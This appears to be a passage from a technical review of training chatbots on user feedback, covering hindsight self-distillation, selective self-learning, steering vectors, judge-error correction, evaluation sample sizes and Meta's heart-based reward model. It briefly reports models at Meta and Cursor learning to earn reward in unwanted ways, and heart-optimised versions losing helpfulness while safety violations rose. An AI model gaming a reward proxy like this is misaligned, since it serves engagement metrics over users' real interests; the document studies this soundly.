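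A real model does the opposite because it is prompted to use the message as guidance for a better answer. That is probably why the method can work, but this process differs from the one in the proof. The correction is also flawed because Z depends on the reply. If a reply made every possible next message more rewarding by the same amount, r and log Z would rise equally and the signal wouldn't change. The case for the method therefore depends on experiments.

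### Results on logged conversations

For the main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on WildFeedback, the subset of WildChat chosen for its feedback, and tested each model before and after training. About 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in WildFeedback contain no follow-up. The remaining 14,000 gave about 50,000 interactions, each with a context, a reply and the user's next message.

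| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and coding | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, SFT version | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, DPO version | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

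IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning. The SFT version of Olmo3 had learned only from example answers, and the DPO version had also learned from preferences.

All four models improved on AlpacaEval and IFEval, though often by very little. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the 0.2-point gain for the DPO version of Olmo3 amounts to one prompt. Qwen3-4B gained by far the most on AlpacaEval, but its score for mathematics and coding fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The team also chose the learning rate by trying four values on Qwen3-4B, which may have given it an advantage over the other models.

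Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best with models that can reliably interpret a follow-up. Qwen3-8B, which improved on all five tests, fits this explanation better than the Olmo3 models do.

### Learning one user's preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the online version of their method with simulated users. In the first study, Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. Qwen3-8B wrote the user's reactions and judged the results. The judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% of the time after 200. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted.

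In another study, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in sequence, with 500 interactions for each. It kept the earlier preferences while learning the later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the user and the judge because smaller models were too unreliable.

These users were unusually helpful because they were told to comment briefly on how well the reply matched their profile, and on nothing else. The judge saw the same profile and was told to ignore factual errors. The studies show that a model can quickly pick up a consistent style from clear comments, but not how long this would take with someone who comments on one reply in four and mostly talks about the task.

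Li and colleagues measured how large this difference can be by having a language model rate the first piece of feedback in each task. Feedback counted as fully usable if it was relevant, well supported, specific and possible to act on. Simulated users gave fully usable feedback in 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for tasks from WildFB, a set of real conversations taken from WildChat.

### When hindsight teaches the model to guess

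The hindsight policy uses the user's follow-up, which the model won't have when it next answers a similar request. In the vegan pasta example, the follow-up makes the hindsight policy favour vegan recipes. Training then shifts the ordinary policy towards vegan recipes too, although nothing in the original request suggested them. Little counteracts this shift, because people who are happy with ordinary pasta rarely write back to say so, and unrelated follow-ups provide almost no training signal.

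*DemoPSD* (2026) describes the general problem as leakage of privileged information, meaning information that only the hindsight policy has. The ordinary policy can never match a target that depends on information it isn't given. As training continues, it can instead learn to associate requests with the hidden information, and its performance peaks early and then declines.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, found this kind of failure in programming. The hidden information was a successful solution and error messages from tests, not a user's message. They trained three models on one half of a set of problems and tested them on the other half. Self-distillation raised scores on the training problems by 18 to 23 points but lowered scores on the new problems by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points. Reinforcement learning that used only pass or fail results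 raised scores on the new problems by 2.6 to 4.9 points.

This may be less of a problem in conversations than in programming, because a complaint usually contains less information about the answer than a full solution does. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, lists worked solutions as harmful for models that reason at length before answering, and critiques that change only the faulty steps as helpful. "I said YES or NO only" resembles such a critique, since it points to a fault and repeats an instruction from the request. "It should be vegan" differs because it adds a fact that the request didn't include.

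### Separating corrections from preferences

Li and colleagues built their method, selective self-learning, around this difference. The model first splits each user message into separate points and then puts each point in one of three groups by comparing it with the original request:

- *Fix*: every fully valid answer to the request would have to meet this point. "I said YES or NO only" belongs here.
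- *Spec*: the point is compatible with the request, but a valid answer could do without it. The vegan recipe belongs here.
- *Null*: the point gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, because it is vague, conflicts with the request or asks for something new.

Qwen3-8B classified 19.4% of the points in the real conversations as fixes, 42.9% as optional refinements and 37.7% as unusable. Only the fixes were suitable for changing how the model answers everyone.

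Two sets of LoRA adapters then learn from different groups. The "Generalist" adapters learn the fixes by hindsight self-distillation, with only the fixes in the hindsight prompt. A second term in the loss, with half the weight, keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The "Specialist" adapters learn from the optional refinements. They read the request and the Generalist's answer, and output either KEEP, or APPLY with a short instruction. If the output is APPLY, the Generalist revises its answer once. The Specialist doesn't see the feedback when the model is in use, so it has to predict from the request and the answer whether a refinement fits.

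Li and colleagues trained on 15,000 of the real interactions and compared their method with their own rerun of ordinary hindsight self-distillation. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Training method | Qwen3-8B, IFEval | Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Ministral3-14B, IFEval | Ministral3-14B, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Hindsight self-distillation | 79.8 | 41.8 | 63.5 | 60.8 |
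| Generalist only | 84.4 | 47.0 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Generalist and Specialist | 86.4 | 47.7 | 69.7 | 66.4 |

In the rerun, hindsight self-distillation made both models worse on these two tests, on MMLU-Pro and in a comparison with the logged replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues had reported that Qwen3-8B improved on every test. The rerun used different conversations, fewer interactions and a LoRA adapter. Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival method than their own. Still, the rerun shows that the original gains don't automatically carry over to a similar log.

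The evidence for separating fixes from refinements is mixed. When Li and colleagues sent both through the Generalist, Qwen3-8B scored 82.9 on IFEval, little better than with no training and below the 84.4 it reached with fixes alone. But Ministral3-14B scored 67.6, slightly above its result with fixes alone. The Specialist helped both models, but unlike the other methods, it has an extra chance to improve each answer. It flagged 14% of Ministral3-14B's answers for a change on IFEval and none on MMLU-Pro.

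The sorting is also imperfect. Another language model reviewed samples from the real conversations and agreed with 83% to 85% of the assignments in each group. No people checked the assignments, so the two models could share misunderstandings.

### Steering the model without retraining it

Selective self-learning is designed to infer from the request when a preference applies. *UPSHIFT* instead stores each user's preferences separately and leaves the model's weights unchanged. As a language model produces text, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. *UPSHIFT* estimates how a user's feedback tends to change these numbers, then adds the same change to them when the model generates later replies.

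For each past conversation s, software records the hidden state of the first reply, h₍s,0₎, and that of a reply written after the user's feedback, h₍s,1₎. With S conversations, the user's vector is the average difference:

v = (1 ÷ S) × Σₛ (h₍s,1₎ − h₍s,0₎)

When the user asks something new, the software adds α × v to the hidden state at one layer of the model, where α sets the strength. Any single difference mixes the user's taste with the topic and the progress of the task. The hope is that the topics cancel out over many conversations and the taste remains. Setting α to 0 restores the original model, so a user could erase what the system had learned by deleting one vector.

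The researchers tested this with 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. Each user held 60 four-round conversations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the same profile, judged replies on ten new topics. The results are Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The best setting raised Qwen3-8B from 1364 to 1605 and Qwen3-32B from 1342 to 1592. A gap of that size corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons.

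Much of this effect may not be specific to each user. For five of the users, the researchers swapped in other people's vectors. The user's own vector did better, but only by 32 to 72 points on Qwen3-8B and 37 to 105 on Qwen3-32B, depending on the settings. The ratings come from separate sets of comparisons, so subtracting one from the other isn't reliable. Still, the small differences suggest that users' vectors have a lot in common, perhaps because most feedback asks for a more thorough or better-fitting answer. Reversing a user's vector hurt results far more, with gaps of up to about 240 and 282 points between the normal and reversed versions.

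A single vector also can't represent preferences that depend on the situation, such as short answers about cooking and long ones about law. The method needs access to the model's internals, so people who use a closed model through its text interface can't apply it.

### How much annotation remains

None of these methods asks annotators to label the logged conversations. Earlier human judgments can still reach the model by other routes.

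| Method | Where earlier human judgments may enter |
|---|---|
| RLHI with rewrites | The reward model that filters the pairs |
| RLHI with ranked replies | The reward model that picks both replies in each pair |
| RLHI for reasoning | The step labels in PRM800K, which tell the simulated user where the error is |
| Hindsight self-distillation | The model's trained ability to follow instructions; the selection of conversations in WildFeedback |
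| Selective self-learning | The same ability, which the model uses to sort feedback and write training targets |
| UPSHIFT | The same ability, plus the validation data used to choose the layer and strength |

RLHI depends most clearly on such judgments. It filters with a reward model, Athene-RM-8B. Reward models usually learn from human comparisons, although Jin and colleagues don't state what this one learned from. Without the filter, the reported gain fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. The rest of the gain needed both the conversations and a model of what makes a good answer.

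Kleine Buening and colleagues tested how much the selection of conversations matters by training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random ones from WildChat. Its AlpacaEval score rose by 1.4 points, compared with 2.6 when the conversations were selected, and its IFEval score rose by 0.6 points, compared with 1.1. Its performance in mathematics and coding fell by 0.6 points, whereas it had risen by 1.5 with selection. Random conversations therefore produced about half of the gain in following instructions. The team didn't test a model that had never learned to follow instructions, and such a model might not be able to use a complaint to improve its answer.

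For a company that already owns a good reward model and an instruction-tuned model, this inheritance costs nothing extra and saves money on new labels. It matters more if the aim is to learn things that annotators missed, because a filter that discards every rewrite the reward model scores poorly will discard some cases in which the user was right and the earlier annotators would have disagreed. The bare "YES" could be one of these cases, even though the user had asked for it twice. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that LLM judges can make the same mistake.

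## Testing whether the feedback improved the model

A model can improve after retrospective training for reasons unrelated to what users said. For example, it may have copied a stronger model's replies or learned from a reward model that filtered the data. To show that the feedback itself helped, a developer needs a control that leaves out the feedback and keeps everything else the same. The table lists the main tests, roughly in order of how much they can show about real users.

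| Test | What it can show | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out conversations | How a model handles real requests it hasn't trained on | The old model's replies to the same requests |
| Benchmarks | Whether general abilities rose or fell | A model trained on equally many random conversations |
| LLM judge | Which of two replies a language model prefers overall | Rewrites made without the feedback |
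| Complaint check | Whether a reply fixes what the user objected to | Rewrites of the same reply made without the feedback |
| Randomised live comparison | How users react to the new model | The old model, redeployed at the same time |

Held-out conversations, which the developer keeps out of training, contain real requests, but each recorded reaction is to the old reply. If a new model answers the question about water with a bare "YES", the complaint in the log no longer applies, and nobody knows what the user would have written instead. In *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction*, Zhao and Jiang (2026) avoid this problem by keeping the logged reply fixed and testing how well a model predicts the reaction to it. On conversations with a sales assistant, their predictor correctly predicted whether the user's problem was resolved more than 75%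 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the predictor learned from old replies and may misjudge new kinds of reply, so Zhao and Jiang still call for a final test with people or live users. Jin and colleagues used another model, o3, in place of the users.

Benchmarks use the same questions for every model, so they are good for detecting damage, such as a loss of mathematical ability. They are of little use for checking whether a model has stopped doing what annoyed its users. They also need the random-conversation control, because training on ordinary chat logs can raise scores by itself, as Kleine Buening and colleagues found.

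A more specific test is to check whether new replies fix what the user complained about. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) turns each user's feedback into rules phrased as instructions and has a model judge new replies against them. For the water example, the rule might be "Answer with only YES or NO." The control needs as many attempts as the version with feedback, since a second attempt can improve a reply even without feedback. *DeFAb* (2026), which concerns scientific reasoning, gives both versions one proposal and one revision, with the same limits on calls and output.

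Only a live comparison records how users react to the new model's replies. The old model has to run at the same time because users also change, so Chen and colleagues brought back their initial tangram-playing model in the last round. However, a live comparison of two models can't show which part of the training caused a difference, and users may be happy with a wrong answer.

### How a judge's errors can reverse a result

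*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge with two numbers, which a developer can estimate by having people label a sample of the same cases. Applied to a choice between replies, sensitivity (q₁) is the probability that the judge picks the new reply when it really is better. Specificity (q₀) is the probability that it picks the old reply when the old one is better. If the new reply is better in a share θ of cases, the judge will pick it in a share

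p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Suppose the new replies are better 60% of the time. The judge is fond of polished writing and recognises only 60% of these improvements, but it is right about 90% of the cases where the old reply is better. It then picks the new reply in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40% of cases, and a real improvement looks like a defeat. A developer who knows both rates can correct this figure in the same way as a feedback decoder's total:

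θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60%

The denominator measures the quality of the judge. When it is close to zero, small errors in the estimates change the answer enormously.

The correction can also go wrong if the judge is better at assessing one model than the other. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark answers to biology questions. The judge scored 0.38 on this measure for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one biology comparison, using the same correction for both models indicated with high confidence that the better model was worse. A developer who measures a judge's errors on the old model's replies should therefore measure them again on the new model's.

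### Rewrites with and without feedback

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints helps a model write better replies. They took 1,000 exchanges from LMSYS and 1,000 from WildChat, all ones where their decoder had detected negative feedback. GPT-4o-mini wrote two new replies for each exchange, one using only the user's request and the other also using the logged reply and the complaint.

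A reward model built on Llama 3 then scored the replies. In one version of the test, it was given both the request and the complaint, and in the other, only the request. The table shows how often the first reply in each comparison scored higher.

| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint shown | LMSYS, complaint hidden | WildChat, complaint shown | WildChat, complaint hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch against the logged reply | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
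| With feedback against the logged reply | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| With feedback against from scratch | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |
| Old model's next reply against its first | 58% | 25% | 74% | 29% |

The 19% and 9% are the least surprising results. If a user complains that a pasta recipe should have been vegan, a scorer shown only the request for pasta has no reason to prefer the vegan version. The columns where the scorer saw the complaint are a fairer test, and the feedback gave no advantage there either. With 1,000 comparisons, 48% is close enough to 50% to be explained by chance, but 44% is not.

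The two kinds of rewrite differed in more than the feedback, though. GPT-4o-mini was given the weaker model's reply only when it used the complaint, and it may have kept some of that reply's faults. The decoder's negative labels were often wrong, so many of the "complaints" may have been ordinary messages unrelated to the reply.

### Training on the rewrites

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on GPT-4o-mini's new replies, using 20,000 conversations for each version. As a further control, they trained on replies written from scratch to requests from random conversations. The table shows scores averaged over five training runs.

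| Test, model and log | Random conversations, from scratch | Complaints, from scratch | Complaints, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.37 | 6.53 | 6.68 |
| MT-Bench, Vicuna, WildChat | 6.19 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral, LMSYS | 6.02 | 5.87 | 5.86 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral, WildChat | 5.96 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench, Vicuna, LMSYS | 28.90 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| WildBench, Vicuna, WildChat | 28.74 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
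| WildBench, Mistral, LMSYS | 49.02 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| WildBench, Mistral, WildChat | 56.16 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

The last two columns use conversations selected the same way but differ in how GPT-4o-mini wrote the replies. Using the feedback raised the MT-Bench score in three of four settings and lowered the WildBench score in all four. Both Vicuna models trained with feedback scored below the untrained Vicuna's 26.0 on WildBench.

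Comparing the first two columns shows whether it helps to know which replies drew complaints, even without using the text of the complaints. On MT-Bench, this helped Vicuna and hurt Mistral. On WildBench, it never helped, although only the drop for Mistral on WildChat was statistically significant.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the two benchmarks give different results because their questions are written differently. MT-Bench questions average 92 tokens and WildBench questions average 499. People who write long requests have usually said what they want, and a model that has learned to guess what users haven't said may follow their instructions less closely. Hindsight self-distillation can also teach a model to guess in this way.

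The WildBench losses are more convincing than the MT-Bench gains. They appeared in every setting, and when the team rescored the WildChat-trained Vicuna models with WildBench's own judging instructions, the version trained with feedback still came last. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and the five training runs show how much the scores vary from run to run, but not how much they would change with a different set of 80.

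### The reply that judges miss the improvement

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued that feedback does help, but that the usual way of scoring replies hides the benefit. They took 1,000 complaints from public chat logs and had a large model (Gemini-3-Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revise the replies, with and without the complaint. Both revisions started from the original reply, which removes one of the confounds in Liu's experiment.

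A stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, then scored the revisions in two ways. In the complaint check, it received the complaint and judged whether the revision had dealt with it. In the pairwise test, it received the conversation up to the request, but not the complaint, and chose the better of the two revisions.

| Real conversations | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Issue fixed, with feedback | 89% | 53% |
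| Issue fixed, without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Judge preferred the revision with feedback | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge preferred the revision without feedback | 55.4% | 51.8% |
| Judge preferred the revision with feedback when only that one fixed the issue | 34% of 215 | 54% of 274 |

The bottom row is the main evidence for their argument. It covers cases where only one of the two replies fixed the user's problem, according to the complaint check, and the judge often preferred the other reply.

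To test this where the right answer was known, the team planted errors in o3's answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. One planted error removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. Simulated users then told the models how to fix each error. Gemini-3-Flash repaired 95.6% of the answers with this help and 86.3% without it. Qwen3-8B repaired 80.8% with help and 49.2% without it, according to the detailed results, though the paper's main text gives lower figures for both. Feedback that said only "Wrong" also raised the repair rate, by about 3 percentage points for Gemini-3-Flash and 10 for Qwen3-8B.

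When only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it 81% of the time for Qwen3-8B but only 55% for Gemini-3-Flash. The judge could recognise such errors when nothing else differed, choosing the original answer over the altered one at least 96.6% of the time. But revisions differ in many other ways. The models made more corrections to content with feedback and more changes to style without it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge gave too much weight to style.

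### How well the reply holds up

The complaint check is much less reliable on real conversations than on planted errors. Its agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.81 on planted errors, but only 0.24 on 63 usable examples from real conversations. If the annotators and the check each approved about 60% of revisions, the average of the four rates in the table, a kappa of 0.24 means they agreed about 64% of the time, compared with 52% expected by chance.

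The bottom row of the table relies on this check being right about both revisions. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the check, so the 34% is weak evidence that the judge was wrong. The 55% from planted errors is better evidence, and it shows that the judge often misses real corrections but doesn't consistently prefer the faulty reply.

The check also favours revisions made with feedback, because it tests whether a reply made the change requested in the complaint, and only one version was written using the complaint. A reply could pass and still be worse overall. The check covers new errors, but the annotators said they couldn't guarantee that a revision was free of them. They also found it too hard to choose between whole replies, so the study has no human preferences to compare with the judge's.

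The 19- and 27-point gains also apply only to the roughly half of the feedback left after the team filtered out personal preferences. Liu and colleagues kept everything their decoder labelled negative.

| | Liu and colleagues | Don-Yehiya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback used | All detected complaints | Complaints that seemed to apply to everyone |
| Reply without feedback | Written from the request alone | Revised from the original reply |
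| Pairwise scorer | Reward model, with and without the complaint | LLM judge, without the complaint |
| Training on the new replies | Yes | No |

The last row matters most for retrospective training because a trained model has to answer the next user without a complaint to guide it, while a model revising a reply can see the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training, but they didn't test this. Their argument also doesn't explain the WildBench results well. They say judges do worst when they are about as capable as the model they are judging. Liu's judge was GPT-4 and the trained models had 7 billion parameters, so it should have been able to detect their improvements. It's hard to attribute Mistral's fall from 51.66 to 31.80 to a judge that overlooked better answers.

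### Does model strength explain the conflict?

Model strength probably explains part of the disagreement about rewriting. A strong model needs feedback less often because it finds many faults by itself, but it uses feedback better when it does need it. Gemini-3-Flash failed to fix about 300 of the 1,000 real issues unaided, but fixed 215 of those (72%) when given the complaint. Qwen3-8B failed on about 740 and fixed 274 of those (37%) with the complaint.

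Some models barely respond to feedback. In the coding tasks of *Seq@K* (2026), which gives models repeated rounds of feedback, 48% of the revisions by Qwen3 Coder Flash were identical to its previous attempt. The figure was 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and zero for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. A study that uses a model that doesn't respond to complaints will find that complaints don't help. The old models in Liu's logs show a similar difference. ChatGPT's next reply was better than its first in 74% of the WildChat cases, compared with 58% in LMSYS, where many replies came from the weaker Vicuna-13B.

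The judge's capability relative to the model's also matters. Gemini-3.1-Pro, acting as judge, recognised 95% of the planted errors that GPT-OSS-20B could repair only with feedback. It recognised 81% of such errors when Qwen3-8B was the model and 55% when Gemini-3-Flash was. Qwen3-8B was 68% accurate when it judged its own revisions. This fits Jin's result, where a strong judge, o3, favoured a small model trained on rewrites with feedback. It also fits Liu's, where the scorer was probably no more capable than GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the replies.

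But on real conversations, Gemini-3.1-Pro preferred the revisions without feedback even for Qwen3-8B, by 51.8% to 35.0%, so something else must be involved. Hiding the complaint from the judge and the kind of feedback are both plausible causes. To separate them, researchers could have a weak and a strong model revise the same replies, with and without the complaints, and then have the same judge compare the revisions twice, once seeing the complaint and once not. People would need to check a sample of the verdicts. Neither study did this.

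### A test plan for one update

Suppose a company wants to train its chatbot on rewrites of 20,000 replies that drew complaints. Before training, it sets aside a group of users whose conversations it will use only for testing. It then prepares four models:

- the old model, unchanged
- the update, trained on rewrites that use the complaints
- a no-feedback version, trained on rewrites of the same replies made without the complaints
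- a random version, trained on 20,000 rewrites from random conversations, also made without feedback.

Comparing the update with the no-feedback version shows what the content of the complaints adds. Comparing the no-feedback version with the random version shows whether it helps to know which replies drew complaints. Comparing the update with the old model shows the effect of the whole process.

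**Benchmarks.** The company first checks all four models for lost abilities. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for how many questions this takes when both models answer the same ones:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × V ÷ δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question. With z₁ = 1.96, the test wrongly reports a difference between equally good models 5% of the time, and with z₂ = 0.84, it detects a true difference of δ 80% of the time. In Miller's example, V is 1/9 and δ is 3 percentage points, so the test needs 969 questions. Under the same assumptions, a benchmark with 80 questions could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

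**Complaint check.** Next, each model answers requests where a reserved user complained about the original reply, without seeing the complaint. Human reviewers read the complaint and mark whether each new reply has the same fault, without knowing which model wrote it. The company uses only complaints that would apply to most people making the request.

Suppose the company wants to detect a 5-point difference, with the update avoiding the fault in 60% of cases and the no-feedback version in 55%. If only the update succeeds on 15% of requests and only the no-feedback version succeeds on 10%, V is 0.25 − 0.05² = 0.2475. The company is making three comparisons, which raises the risk that at least one shows a difference by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across all comparisons, not just those a user reports. The strictest correction divides the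 5% threshold by three, which raises z₁ to 2.39. The formula then gives about 1,040 requests, each from a different user. If about 48% of complaints apply generally, as in Don-Yehiya's data, the company needs to start with roughly 2,170 complaints.

**Live comparison.** Finally, the company randomly assigns users to the old model or the update. It leaves out the other two versions because they probably differ little from the update, and detecting a difference a third as large takes about nine times as many users. Suppose users complain in 20% of conversations with the old model, and the company wants to detect a fall to 18%. The groups contain different people, so V is the sum of their variances, 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.3076. With δ = 0.02 and z₁ back at 1.96, each group needs about 6,040 conversations.

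That assumes the conversations are independent, but someone who complains once is more likely to complain again. With m conversations per user and a correlation of ρ between them, the company needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many conversations. With five conversations per user and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 1.8. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which repeated each task 13 times, the factor was between 2.4 and 12.4, so the original sample-size calculation no longer applied.

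The company also has to detect the complaints. If its decoder finds 60% of them and has a 2% false alarm rate, as in the earlier example, the measured complaint rates are 13.6% and 12.4%, and the 2-point difference shrinks to 1.16 points.

| Assumption added | Conversations per group | Users per group |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation per user, perfect detection | 6,040 | 6,040 |
| Five conversations per user, correlation 0.2 | 10,870 | 2,170 |
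| Decoder finds 60% of complaints, with 2% false alarms | 23,770 | 4,750 |

The full comparison therefore needs about 9,500 users and 47,500 conversations, which is easy for a large chatbot company but beyond most academic teams. Complaints can also fall because dissatisfied users leave, so the company should track how many people in each group come back. It should also have reviewers rate a random sample of replies from both groups.

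If the update beats the old model with live users but only ties with the no-feedback version in the complaint check, the company can still release it. But the company would have little reason to use the complaints in its next round of rewrites, since it could probably get much the same result without them.

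## Training on live feedback from annotators, reactions and product use

In the test plan above, live users try the update once so the company can decide whether to release it. Online feedback methods repeat that step and use each round of judgments to train the next model. The judgments reach the developer at very different speeds, depending on whether they come from paid annotators, chatbot users who leave a heart, or programmers who keep or delete the code a model wrote. At Meta and Cursor, models learned to earn reward in ways the companies didn't want.

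### RLHF with repeated annotation

The reward model in RLHF gives each reply a score r(x, y). If an annotator prefers reply y⁺ to reply y⁻, training adjusts the reward model to minimise

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The S-shaped function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a predicted probability that the annotator prefers y⁺. If the annotator prefers the bare "YES" to "YES, water is wet.", and the reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(0.8), or 69%, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 31% and the loss 1.17. Adding 10 to every score would change neither the probability nor the loss, because both depend only on the gap.

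The policy then trains to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x))

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that copy, and β sets its strength. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β)

In the water example, the starting model was three times as likely to give the long reply (0.6) as the bare "YES" (0.2). With a score gap of 0.8 and β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the relative probability of "YES" by exp(1.6), about 5, so "YES" becomes 1.65 times as likely as the long reply. With β = 0.1, "YES" becomes about 1,000 times as likely.

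Developers need the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for replies like those annotators have compared. Suppose that in the first comparisons, annotators often preferred a short answer to a padded one. The reward model may learn that shorter is better, and the policy may start answering "Why is the sky blue?" with "Scattering." The earlier model never produced such an answer, so no annotator has compared one with a proper explanation. The reward model scores it highly, and further training makes such answers more common.

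A new round of annotation can correct this. The developer samples replies from the current policy, and annotators mark the explanation as better than the single word. The developer retrains the reward model on the old and new comparisons, then uses its corrected scores to train the policy. Annotators therefore spend their time on the model's current faults instead of ones that training has already removed.

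The developer has to pay for each round. If a company wants 10,000 comparisons and each takes an annotator five minutes at $30 an hour, the work takes about 833 hours and costs $25,000. Forty annotators working 30 hours a week would finish in about five days. Checking a legal argument or a long program would take much more than five minutes. Ranking several replies at once costs less per comparison. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine replies at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, although pairs from one ranking overlap.

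Training, testing and release add to the delay. In their 2025 post on Tab, Jackson and colleagues wrote that most other providers trained on static datasets or used paid labelers, and released a new model only every few months. They were describing competitors, and a company can run several rounds of annotation between releases, so the time between releases doesn't show how long one round takes. Companies still pay for annotation, and OpenAI's Project Lily is one example.

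### Hearts at Meta

Meta's system gets part of its signal from users. Han and colleagues checked which reactions (hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down) correlated with users returning to Meta AI. When the share of replies with a heart on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

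This is a correlation, and people who enjoy chatting with a bot probably leave more hearts and return more often, whatever it writes. Ten percentage points is also 100 times the share of messages that get a heart, which is only 0.1%. Even if hearts did cause people to return, Meta's largest gain, from 0.1% to 0.128%, would increase the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

**Training a reward model on hearts.** Annotators compare two replies to the same request, but a heart applies to a single reply, so Meta couldn't use the pairwise loss. Instead, the team trained a version of Llama 3 8B to predict the probability that a reply would get a heart, called P[Love]. To check that a model can learn to rank replies from unpaired labels, they took a public set of comparisons from Anthropic and kept one random reply from each pair, labelled 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward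 model trained on these replies picked the preferred reply only 3% less accurately than one trained on pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples. However, most of the replies labelled 0 in Meta's own data had not been judged by anyone, whereas those in this experiment had all been rejected by an annotator.

Hearts made up 10% of the million training examples, about 100 times their real share, so the model's predictions are too high for ordinary use. If Meta picked the examples without hearts at random, dividing the predicted odds by 111 corrects this, because the odds of a heart are 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.111 in the training data and 0.001 ÷ 0.999 = 0.001 in production. A prediction of 50% means odds of 1, which become 1 ÷ 111 = 0.009, or a probability of about 0.9%.

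A reply that the model rates at 50% would therefore get a heart less than 1% of the time, which is still nine times the average rate. The correction never changes which of two replies scores higher, so it matters when someone reads the score as the chance of getting a heart, but not when the model only has to pick the best reply.

**Testing the prediction.** The team took ten earlier models that it had not trained to earn hearts and scored their replies to the same 10,000 prompts. Each model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users had tried it. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would be strong. Han and colleagues suggest using the score, alongside other checks, to block any release that would reduce the number of hearts.

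Such a check works best on models that haven't been trained to score well on it. A model rewarded for a high score can raise it through features that happen to accompany hearts, and the old correlation may then no longer hold.

**Updating the policy.** The team started from Llama 3 70B and combined the heart score with the two reward models built on annotators' judgments, for helpfulness and safety. Each of the three had its own set of prompts. The policy wrote four replies to each prompt and was trained on the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A run took one to two days on 256 H100 chips, not counting the time to collect the hearts, which came from a stored log.

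### What more hearts cost

Meta trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to heart reactions, and assigned users to them at random. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts (helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Live heart rate, relative to baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
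| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
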